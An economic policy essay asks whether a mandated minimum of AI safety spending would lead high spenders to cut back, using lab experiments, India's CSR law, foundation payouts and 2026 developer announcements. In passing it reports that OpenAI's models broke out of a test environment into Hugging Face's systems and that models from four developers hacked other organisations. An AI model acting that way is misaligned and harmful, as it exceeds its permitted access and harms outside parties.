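### What a minimum does to motivation

People sometimes do less when someone forces them to do what they were already doing willingly. The best-known experiment on this is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One player, the agent, received 120 points and could transfer any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double. The principal first decided whether to impose a minimum transfer. An entirely selfish agent would transfer exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a selfish principal who expected this would always impose the minimum.

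The available minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Agents stated what they would transfer in either case.

| Available minimum | Average transfer if left free | Average transfer if the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The lowest minimum did the most harm, halving the average transfer. It forced very little out of selfish agents and still offended the generous ones. A minimum of 20 also offended people, but it got enough out of the selfish agents to make up for most of the loss. Most of the agents who had reacted badly told the experimenters that they saw the principal's decision as a sign of distrust.

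The averages also give a rough estimate of d, the fraction of their excess that high spenders give up. With a minimum of 5, the average fell from 20.1 points above the minimum to 7.2 points above it, a drop of 64 percent. The equivalent drops were 42 percent for a minimum of 10 and 19 percent for a minimum of 20. The true values of d are probably higher, because some agents were below these levels when there was no minimum, which pulls down the starting average. But even with the lowest minimum, the average agent stayed well above it, so agents typically gave up much of their excess but not all of it.

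Replications of the experiment have produced weaker effects. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times. Some agents again reduced their transfers in response to control, but the reductions were usually too small to make control clearly counterproductive. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the laboratory evidence from different countries as mixed, and suggest that the institutions people live under may affect how they react to control.

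Field evidence is divided as well. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues found little support for hidden costs in data from nearly 3,000 households. An experiment with 693 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did find them. The workers copied information from photographs, and some learned they could mark no more than 8 of 20 photographs as unreadable. The researchers deliberately let workers evade this rule by typing in nonsense. Output fell by 5.5 percent on average. It fell by 8.7 percent among workers who had spent the most time on an earlier batch, and not at all among the rest. The largest drop was on the most difficult photographs. If safety researchers reacted in the same way, C's budget might stay at 20 while its best people put less effort into the hardest problems.

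Companies may not react as individuals do, though, and a law differs from a minimum set by a distrustful boss. In another version of Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, the experimenters set the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave more than they did when a principal chose to impose the same minimum. Legislation that covers the whole industry is closer to this version, because it doesn't single out C as untrustworthy. In another experiment, the minimum no longer reduced voluntary effort when it bound both parties. This result favours a pact that developers negotiate among themselves, as the people who wrote the state safety laws have asked them to do, over a rule imposed by a hostile legislature.

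A large company can lose motivation even if nobody there feels insulted. Before the law, C's executives must decide how much safety research is enough, and an executive who wants 20 units can argue that nobody else will take responsibility. After the law, the finance department can say the official answer is 10. The safety team may also end up reporting to the lawyers, whose job is to ensure compliance and who have no particular reason to want more. A developer whose founders control the board and care about safety could resist this for years, but one with outside investors and a new chief executive might not. The experiments on individuals can't show how common either kind of company would be.

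### Holding back to keep the floor low

Soviet planners based a factory's next target on its latest output. Managers who exceeded the plan could expect a harder one the following year, so they learned to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a required minimum for safety research spending could produce it if lawmakers treat the highest spender as evidence of what every company can afford.

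Suppose that spending 20 units this year instead of 10 is worth 3 units to C after costs, but C expects lawmakers to respond by raising the floor to 20 for the following three years. C would willingly spend 20 in a good year, but in a bad year the higher floor would cost it 4 units. If C thinks good and bad years are equally likely, the expected cost is 2 units a year, or 6 in total. That is more than the 3 units it would gain this year, so C does better to stay at 10.

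Unlike a Soviet factory, though, C has rivals, and a floor of 20 would bind them as well. If stopping A and B from undercutting it is worth more than 3 units to C over the three years, C should spend 20 openly to show lawmakers that it can be done. The ratchet therefore discourages high spending by developers that want to stay free to cut it later, but encourages it among those that are committed to it and want their rivals to match it.

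The small number of frontier developers makes the effect stronger. In an industry of 5,000 firms, one firm's budget has little influence on the next rule, but with three or six developers, C's figure may be the main evidence a committee has.

If lawmakers raise the floor in response to safety progress, as the AI Futures Project suggested, a developer that wanted to keep it low would have a reason to produce unimpressive results or delay publishing good ones, even if it spent the full required amount. Setting a schedule in advance would avoid much of this.

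C can also reduce only the safety research it reports. It could keep doing 20 units, report 10 to the regulator and book the rest as product development. This is relabelling in reverse, and it makes the evidence hard to interpret. An outsider who sees C's reported share fall from 20 to 10 might conclude that the floor has become a ceiling, even though C is doing as much safety research as before.

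### What C would do under each mechanism

The timing of a fall could help distinguish these explanations. If C is using its rivals' research in place of its own, its spending should fall as theirs rises, and it should mainly cut research that others can use. If C fears the ratchet, it should be most cautious shortly before lawmakers review the floor. A lost signal should matter most at developers whose customers ask only for proof of compliance. A loss of motivation might not show up in spending, at least at first.

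The table applies each mechanism to C, which spends 20 units before a floor of 10.

| | C falls to exactly 10 | C falls part of the way | C stays at 20 or rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | Outsiders ask only whether C complies, or C can't afford to stand out | A reputation for care keeps some value, but less than 10 units | Outsiders compare amounts, and C can afford to stay out of A's reach |
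| Substitution | C wants a fixed total and counts A's and B's work as equal to its own | C wants to contribute personally, or needs much of the work for its own models | C gets no use from its rivals' work, or gives more because they can no longer exploit it |
| Loss of motivation | Managers adopt the legal minimum as their own standard | Some staff and executives lose commitment, as most agents did in the experiment | C helped to negotiate the floor or doesn't see it as a sign of distrust |
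| Ratchet | C expects lawmakers to raise the floor to whatever it spends | C expects them to raise it only part of the way | C wants a higher floor for its rivals, or lawmakers have fixed future floors in advance |

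## What developers spend on safety without a requirement, and whether it lasts

The budgets of developers A, B and C are hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several figures on their actual safety efforts, but none of those below is an audited share of compute or research spending.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, 2023 | OpenAI | A pledge of compute to one safety team | Unnamed sources told reporters that OpenAI didn't deliver |
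| About 20 percent, August 2026 | OpenAI | The extra compute that monitoring adds to the work it covers | None known |
| More than 100 staff, November 2026 | Anthropic | People moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | None known |
| At least six weeks, November 2026 | Anthropic | The delay to one training run | None known |
| 5 percent, November 2026 | Gan | An assumption in a model | None possible, since Gan measured no developer |

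### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, over four years, as Gan notes. In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, ARI describes this as 20 percent of OpenAI's "compute budget", which would have been a much larger promise. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after four. If it doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the share would fall to 5 percent after one year and less than 0.1 percent after four.

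Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had never fulfilled even that commitment. According to its unnamed sources, vice president of research Bob McGrew told the team that OpenAI was declining its requests for compute, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Fortune. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

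OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", so anonymous sources are not the only evidence of a shortage. In August 2024, another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. This is one person's estimate, made four months after he quit.

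The pledge covered one team, and OpenAI also did other safety work, so the total share of its compute spent on safety may have fallen by less than these accounts suggest. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much compute the team received.

### What the 2026 figures count

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The following month OpenAI announced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that the company won't bill customers for the extra cost.

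The 20 percent is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, so it is not the share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to safety. If the monitored work takes up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring adds 5 units to every 100, which is a little under 5 percent of the new total. If the monitored work takes up only a twentieth, monitoring adds 1 unit. A regulator would also have to decide whether monitoring counts as research.

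Anthropic's figures are even harder to convert to a percentage. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Anthropic had 1,000 technical staff, 100 people would be 10 percent of them, and if it had 4,000, 2.5 percent. Some of the work is also ordinary computer security, which a strict definition of safety research might exclude. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

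Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. How much safety research the delay produces depends on how Anthropic uses its staff and chips in the meantime. If the chips run other capability experiments for those six weeks, the delay will produce very little safety research.

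Outsiders can't confirm the dates because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The piece also notes that Anthropic had already told prospective investors about the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which put it at "more than a month". Tech Trenches is very critical of the company but believes the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is weak verification, but it is more than OpenAI's 2023 pledge had.

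Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so each percentage point of that spending was about $90 million. The prospectus gives much less information about how much went to safety. Gan's figure of at least 73 percent for everything except serving paying customers combines safety and capability research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and lists no safety share among his ten main takeaways. In his reading, Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

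A month later Amodei stressed those costs, writing that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Investors want to hear that safety costs little, while the public wants to hear that the company makes sacrifices for it. Both statements could be true, but neither includes a figure.

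Outside measurement seems feasible. From August to October 2026, the research nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator with similar access could estimate the company's safety share, which is probably easier to measure than the speed of its research.

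### Do incidents raise effort?

One view is that developers spend more on safety when the danger is vivid, so a required minimum set in late 2026 would be below what careful developers already spend. The summer of 2026 gave them good reason to spend more. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists four developers that disclosed within two months that their models had hacked other organisations: OpenAI and Anthropic in July, Meta in August and Google in September.

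OpenAI reacted within weeks. Besides the new monitoring, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Later it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If that is accurate, a developer can accept a competitive disadvantage without a law or a promise from its rivals, at least for a while.

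Anthropic fits the pattern less well. Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the six-week delay. A newly listed company has an obvious reason to reassure investors about that, but there are other possible causes, and Amodei describes one. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Safety effort could spread this way, through competition for staff, without fear or a legal requirement. The only evidence for this is his own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think it will help them get the job.

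Investors didn't obviously punish the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

Developers can also move in opposite directions at the same time. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. A required minimum might be below one developer's practice and well above another's, so more effort by careful developers doesn't make it redundant.

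### Do commitments survive competition?

The opposite view is that voluntary effort fades as attention moves on and competition grows, so a required minimum matters most when attention is low. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the clearest case. According to ARI, the company also reportedly rushed safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep a market advantage, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standards for harmful persuasion. By April 2026 OpenAI had disbanded other safety-focused teams too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the departure of so many safety researchers by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to a New Yorker profile quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

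In February 2026, Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, citing its competitors. In July, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI claimed that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments over the previous two years. ARI campaigns for mandatory standards and doesn't list cases in that piece, but events at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with the claim.

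However, a developer can withdraw a promise without cutting its effort. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. By his account, that delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The six-week delay in November also didn't depend on what rivals did, although Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

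Developers' promises are a poor guide to what they would spend on safety without a requirement, because they can overstate or understate it. Spending figures from both quiet and alarming years would help, but outsiders don't have them. OpenAI's effort seems to have followed a cycle, with a generous pledge in 2023, refusals in 2024 and costly measures in 2026. But OpenAI is only one company, and its later growth was mostly in monitoring and security rather than in the kind of research team that had lapsed. This evidence is enough to doubt that the effort of late 2026 will last until 2028, but not enough to predict how far it will fall.

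Some of the 2026 measures would be easier to reverse than others. Anthropic is unlikely to dismantle its secure clusters, but it could quickly return its reassigned staff to their old teams. Many of them came from the teams that train new models, and the next big training run is due to start in January. The number of the 100 still working on safety in mid-2027 will be better evidence of whether the commitment lasts than the announcement was.

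Ownership also affects how long the effort lasts. Anthropic's new shareholders can't vote for cuts on their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust of financially disinterested people can generally elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. These arrangements protect high safety spending for as long as the founders want it. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Founders who believe that may come to see safety staff as a luxury, even without pressure from shareholders.

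### One floor and five baselines

The next table gives invented figures for the share one developer spends on safety over five years. In year 2 a serious incident frightens the industry, and then attention fades. The table assumes that a 10 percent floor raises the developer's share to exactly 10 percent when it would have spent less, and otherwise changes nothing.

| | Share without a law | Share with the floor | Points added |
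|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, quiet | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Year 2, serious incident | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Year 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Year 5, quiet again | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The same floor adds 7 points against the year 1 baseline and nothing against the year 2 baseline. Over the five years it adds 21 points, or 4.2 a year. Someone who treated year 2 as the permanent baseline would conclude that the law adds nothing, while someone who used year 1 would expect it to add 35 points. If the developer used the law as an excuse to drop from 12 to 10 in year 2, the law would still add 19 points in total. In this example, the ceiling effect takes away some points, but far fewer than fading attention would have.

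With a lower floor of 5 percent, roughly where the AI Futures Project would start, the law adds 2 points in each of the two quiet years and nothing in years 2 and 3, for a total of 4. If the developer dropped to the floor in years 2 and 3, it would lose 7 points and then 3, for a total of 10, and the law would do more harm than good.

Lawmakers are most likely to debate a floor around year 2. Becker proposed his bill in October 2026, after the summer's incidents, when opponents could most plausibly say that developers were already doing enough. But a bill takes time to pass and come into force, so the floor would mostly operate in years 3 to 5.

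The same timing can mislead anyone who evaluates the law afterwards. Suppose the law takes effect at the start of year 3 and the developer's share falls from 12 percent to exactly 10. The share would have fallen to 8 without the law, so the law added 2 points, but the drop looks like a floor becoming a ceiling. If the law had instead taken effect at the start of year 2, its supporters would have credited it with the rise from 3 percent to 12, though the incident caused all 9 points.

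Economists often get around this by comparing companies that a law covers with similar companies that it exempts, because a scare affects both groups. That will be difficult for frontier AI because there are only a few developers, a sensible law would cover all of them, and a start-up with a fraction of their compute isn't a good comparison.

### Developers that expect a law

Spending can also change before a law exists. A developer that expects a 10 percent floor may start early because it can't hire and train a safety team overnight. Suppose it would have spent 3 percent each year without the law, but instead spends 8 percent the year before the floor applies and 10 percent the next year. Comparing the two years would suggest that the law raised spending by 2 percentage points, when it actually raised it by 5 points in the first year and 7 in the second.

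If a developer raises its safety spending only to persuade lawmakers that they needn't act, the extra research may last only as long as the threat of a law. If the bill fails, the developer can cut its spending back to 3 percent.

The incentive is reversed when a law uses past spending as a baseline. For example, the 25 percent tax credit that ARI proposes is open only to developers that spend more on safety and security research than they did the previous year. This is sensible, because a government doesn't want to pay for work that a developer would have done anyway. Suppose the credit starts in year 2 and applies only to the increase over the previous year. A developer that plans to spend $100 million in year 1, $150 million in year 2 and $200 million in year 3 would earn 25 percent of $50 million in each of the last two years, or $25 million in total. If it delays $30 million of research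 from year 1 to year 2, it spends $70 million, $180 million and $200 million instead. The increases are then $110 million and $20 million, so the developer earns $32.5 million, which is $7.5 million more for the same research.

A required share could have the same flaw. Suppose a law forbids each developer to fall below its share in the year before the law takes effect. If the developer in the table spends 12 percent in year 2, it must stay at 12 when it would prefer 8, 5 and 3, which adds up to 20 unwanted percentage points over three years. If it holds itself to 6 percent in year 2, the law forces only 4 unwanted points on it. It avoids the other 16 by giving up 6 points of safety research that it wanted to do in the year when it was most worried. The ratchet works the same way after a floor exists, but here the cut comes before the law takes effect, and evaluators would miss it if they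 used the depressed year as the baseline.

In late 2026, developers seem to have had more reason to raise safety spending early than to hold back. Two weeks before the Anthropic announcement, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that the Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and that Congress was preparing for a new debate on AI rules. Amodei was asking for legislation, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The rules he and OpenAI proposed concern tests, capability limits and safeguards, not past spending, so looking careful carried little risk for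 a developer and may have helped it.

Anthropic had disclosed its decision to delay in October, so the election result can't explain it. The company may have acted because it expected tougher rules, or because of the incidents, the listing or plain conviction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September post that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established" (covered in The Straits Times, *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*). He may have meant only that common rules would make it unnecessary for anyone to slow down alone. But if developers regard their present caution as a stopgap, some of it will end when the rules arrive, even at companies that were doing more than the rules require.

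## What high spenders did after a legal minimum arrived

Since 2014, India has required its larger companies to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes. Most had been spending less, but some had been spending more, which put them in the position of developer C. Their response is the closest thing to a test of whether a legal minimum leads high spenders to cut back to it.

### India's 2 percent rule

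Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 covers any company operating in India, including private and foreign ones, that crosses at least one of three thresholds in a financial year: net profits of 50 million rupees (about $625,000), sales of 10 billion rupees ($125 million) or a net worth of 5 billion rupees ($62.5 million). *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) reports that the profit threshold is usually the one that matters, and that about half of the companies in its database were above it.

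A covered company must spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). The government's broad list of acceptable causes includes education, health, poverty relief and the environment. Spending in the normal course of business or on the company's own employees doesn't count.

The rule was at first "comply or explain". Each company had to set up a board committee and publish a CSR policy, but it could spend less than 2 percent if it gave reasons. Dharmapala and Khanna read the reports of 53 of the largest companies and found that about a third had spent the full 2 percent. Nearly all the others gave explanations, most of them brief. Some wrote that the rule was new, or that they hadn't had time to find worthy causes.

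*The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms*, a 2025 book chapter, describes how the government later made the rule stricter. A 2019 amendment removed explanations as a defence and made non-compliance a possible crime. It also required companies to put unspent money in a separate account and, after three years, to hand it over to an approved cause. Companies objected to the criminal penalties, and in 2021 the government replaced them with civil ones. *Impact of adopting mandatory CSR regulations in India on total CSR spending* (Samanta, Guha and Mukherjee, 2022) gives the maximum penalty for a company as twice its CSR obligation or 10 million rupees ($125,000), whichever is less. A large company wouldn't worry about a fine that small, but it might worry about losing control of the unspent money.

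Almost all the research below covers the comply-or-explain years, so there is much more evidence on how high spenders reacted to that soft rule than to the stricter one.

### Companies that were already above 2 percent

*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) found that companies already spending voluntarily on CSR reduced that spending once the law covered them. *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) compares spending over roughly five years on either side of the change. Spending rose from 0.7 percent of profit to 2.2 percent among companies that had been below the 2 percent minimum. Among those that had been above it, spending fell by two thirds, from 10.8 percent to 3.6 percent, which was still well above the minimum on average.

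There are other figures for this drop. Columbia Business School's *Forcing firms do good could have negative impact* reports a 67 percent fall, from an earlier draft of the same research. The school's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) gives 33 percent. The two differ mainly because the 33 percent figure adjusts for what happened at companies the law didn't cover.

To make that allowance, the researchers divided the high spenders into companies the law covered and companies too small to be covered. Relative to the second group, the covered companies cut their CSR spending by 7.87 million rupees, or 29.78 percent of the earlier average. Measured as a share of total assets, their spending fell by 32.57 percent relative to that group, which rounds to Columbia's 33 percent. The 33 percent therefore measures only how much further spending fell at covered high spenders than at similar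 companies outside the law.

The 29.78 percent cut applies only to high spenders, not to all CSR spending. The Columbia brief also claims that the law reduced total spending, but Tantri, one of the two researchers, reports that the total rose by 82 percent. *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022) cites Rajgopal and Tantri's work for a decrease of 26.42 million rupees, more than three times the actual cut of 7.87 million. The larger number must be what the companies spent on average before the law, because 7.87 million is 29.78 percent of 26.4 million.

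The former high spenders also increased their advertising by 24.85 percent, and the extra money roughly equaled what they had cut from CSR. They published less about their CSR work, and what they did publish used fewer words that conveyed virtue or product quality. This fits the theory that a legal minimum makes high spending a weaker signal. One Indian executive, quoted in the earlier Columbia article, remembered charitable giving as "a big reputation builder" that had turned into legal compliance.

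Dharmapala and Khanna found a seemingly opposite result, that a smaller fraction of covered companies advertised at all. Both results make sense if charity and advertising are two ways of buying goodwill. Companies that the law forced to give would then need to advertise less, and companies whose giving no longer impressed anyone would need to advertise more. A developer in C's position might likewise move money from safety research into publicity about how careful it is.

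In theory, the high spenders could have given more to stay ahead of companies that now gave 2 percent. Tantri suggests several reasons why they didn't. They may have run out of good projects, or found that the law's paperwork made each project more expensive. It was also awkward to split one project into a part that met the legal 2 percent and a part that went beyond it. If paperwork was the main obstacle, a better-written law could have prevented some of the cuts.

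### How much of the fall the law caused

Suppose every company in an industry spends 2 percent of its profit on charity in a typical year, but the figure swings between 1 and 3. A researcher picks the companies that spent 3 percent this year and looks at them again next year. On average they will be back at about 2 percent, even if no law has changed. The researcher chose them because they had an unusually high year, and unusual years tend not to repeat. This is *regression to the mean*, and it makes companies chosen for high spending look as though they are cutting back.

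Spending as a share of profit can fall just because profit rises. A company that gives 5 million rupees in a bad year, when its profit is 50 million, is giving 10 percent. If its profit recovers to 140 million and it still gives 5 million, it is giving 3.6 percent. Rising profits may explain some of the fall from 10.8 to 3.6 percent. The falls measured in rupees and against total assets are more reliable, because neither depends on one year's profit.

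A comparison group can remove the drift if the researcher chooses it in the same way as the group being studied. The smaller companies that the law didn't cover had also been spending more than 2 percent, so they should have drifted down too. Tantri's graph shows that they cut back sharply after 2014, as did the companies the law covered. That is why the fall is about 30 percent with the comparison and two thirds without it, although the two figures also use different measures of spending.

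We can use these numbers to roughly estimate d, the fraction of their spending above the minimum that high spenders give up because of the law. If the law cut spending by 30 percent of its earlier level, it took about 3.2 points off the original 10.8 percent. The companies ended at 3.6 percent, so without the law they would have fallen to about 6.8 percent, which is 4.8 points above the minimum. They gave up 3.2 of those 4.8 points, so d is about two thirds. This estimate could easily be far off, because it assumes that the 30 percent figure, which was calculated in rupees, also applies to shares of profit.

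The comparison removes all of the drift only if both groups would have drifted equally, and they may not have. A small company's giving can depend on one owner or one large donation, so it probably varies more from year to year. If so, the smaller companies would have drifted further, and the comparison would understate the law's effect. It would also understate the effect if the law had made charity a weaker signal for all companies, including those it didn't cover.

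The estimate may also be too high. Before 2014, companies largely decided what to report as social or environmental spending. The law's definition excluded ordinary business activity, such as reducing pollution from a company's own factories. A company that had reported pollution control as CSR would have had to leave it out, so its reported CSR spending would have fallen even if it was still doing the work. A cut of about a third is the best available estimate for the high spenders, but it is imprecise.

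### Evidence from the largest companies

Dharmapala and Khanna avoided one of these problems by studying a small group of companies with better records. Most Indian companies didn't have to disclose CSR spending before the law took effect, but the securities regulator had required the 100 largest listed companies to do so a year earlier. Complete figures were available for 55 of them, all profitable.

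| Position before the law | Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | 45 | 0.8 percent | 1.5 percent | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| At or above 2 percent | 10 | 2.7 percent | 2.2 percent | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The ten high spenders had provided more than half of the money. They cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40 percent of the 8.5 billion that the other companies added, so the total still rose by about 16 percent. Their average excess over the minimum fell by roughly 70 percent, from 0.7 percentage points of profit to 0.2. That is close to the two thirds calculated above, but there is no comparison group here because the law covered every large company. The researchers also sorted the companies by their spending in a single year, and regression to the mean affects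 that kind of selection most.

A test on the 45 companies that began below 2 percent was meant to rule out the possibility that spending was just drifting back to normal. The typical company in the whole sample had spent 1 percent, so drift alone should have lowered spending at companies that began between 1 and 2 percent. Their spending instead rose by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.83 points at companies that began below 1 percent.

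This shows that the law pushed companies up towards 2 percent, but it is weaker evidence about the ten that came down. The law's pressure to spend more would have hidden any natural drift in spending among companies between 1 and 2 percent. The ten at the top were also the most likely to have had a year of unusually high spending.

The spending levels companies moved to are better evidence. Spending was widely scattered in 2014, but by 2015 a large number of companies had moved to the legal figure of 2 percent, some from above and some from below. Regression to the mean would bring high spenders down towards their own normal levels, but there is no reason why so many of those levels should be exactly 2 percent. Chhaochharia and colleagues found the same unusual concentration around the legal figure in a much larger sample, and it appeared only after the law took effect.

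Later evidence may be more favourable to the law. CSR spending has grown substantially since these early studies, and most companies now comply, according to the 2025 chapter. The chapter also cites a 2023 paper in which Jai and colleagues argue that companies that began above 2 percent are likely to go further above it if the law doesn't restrict their choices too much. A flexible law might therefore avoid the ceiling problem, though Rajgopal and Tantri did measure cuts over five years.

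### Total spending rose

High spenders can cut while the total goes up, as happened with the 55 large companies. Every measurement shows the total rising, but estimates of the increase vary widely. Tantri reports an 82 percent increase, while Chhaochharia and colleagues found that reported spending roughly tripled, an increase of about 100 billion rupees a year.

The tripling probably overstates new giving, because a company that had given quietly for years and began to disclose it in 2015 would look like a new donor. This problem affects the 16 percent increase at the largest companies less, since they had to disclose in both years, but large companies were also the most likely to be giving already. None of the three figures is adjusted for growth that would have happened without a law.

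Dharmapala and Khanna therefore also compared nearly 4,000 covered and uncovered companies between 2012 and 2015. The law's main effect was to get companies that had spent nothing on CSR to start spending. It raised the probability that a company spent anything by about 33 percentage points. It also raised average spending by about 6 million rupees per company, assuming that companies which reported nothing had spent nothing.

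Most of these new donors seem not to have wanted to give. When the government first announced a compulsory rule in 2010, the value of companies just above the profit threshold fell by 2.6 to 3.3 percent relative to companies just below it. Investors evidently expected the companies to get very little back for the money. We would expect this if the spending was additional, because a company that profited from charity would already have been giving.

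*Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India* (Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski, 2021) has the largest sample, 39,736 companies, and spans the law's first two years. It compares changes at covered and uncovered companies and, separately, companies on either side of the threshold. The law made companies more likely to report CSR spending, but those it covered spent only about 1 percent of profit on average, half the required 2 percent. For many companies, 2 percent was in practice neither a minimum nor a maximum.

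Bansal and colleagues also found that a company tended to be more active in CSR when its peers were, but that this effect weakened once the law set an official figure. They interpret this as a loss of intrinsic motivation. A simpler explanation is that companies had looked to their peers to find out how much was expected of them, and no longer needed to. Either way, it is a bad sign for the voluntary spread of good practice that Amodei described at AI companies, because a safety share might weaken peer influence even at developers that don't cut their budgets.

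Even companies that had no interest in charity and faced almost no enforcement could produce real benefits with the new money. Chhaochharia and colleagues compared school records in districts that received different amounts of education spending under the law. Each additional million rupees was associated with 138 more pupils enrolled for a year, 6 more teachers and 4 more toilets. That is about 7,250 rupees per pupil, less than half of what Indian states typically spent. In a separate comparison, enrolment in districts with the most profitable companies rose only after the law took effect.

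*Beyond disclosure* (Anantharaman, Manchiraju and Misra, 2026) found that how companies spent the money made a difference. It compared independent ratings of Indian companies' social and environmental performance with ratings of similar companies abroad. According to a draft of the paper, 87 percent of the companies that had been below the required 2 percent increased their spending, but only 29 percent reached that level. Ratings improved at companies that spent more, but improved much less where the money went to political causes or family trusts. Only companies with independent and expert CSR committees improved strongly. The researchers point out that companies chose how seriously to comply, so the better ratings may partly reflect the kind of company that takes such a law seriously.

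### American foundations and the 5 percent payout

US private foundations are a second case. These are charities that typically get their money from one family or company and make grants from an endowment. Congress introduced a minimum payout in 1969, and since the early 1980s it has been about 5 percent of a foundation's investment assets each year. Reasonable administrative costs count towards the minimum, and a foundation that falls short owes a tax on the difference.

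Many large foundations with permanent endowments pay out only a little more than the 5 percent minimum, and critics have long complained that they treat the minimum as a maximum. Others pay out far more, particularly those whose living donors add new money every year. Some foundations do bunch near the minimum, but they are mostly ones that want to last forever, and these might choose 5 percent even if there were no law. If a foundation's investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation, it can pay out 5 percent indefinitely, but if it pays out 8 percent, its endowment will lose almost half of its real value in 20 years.

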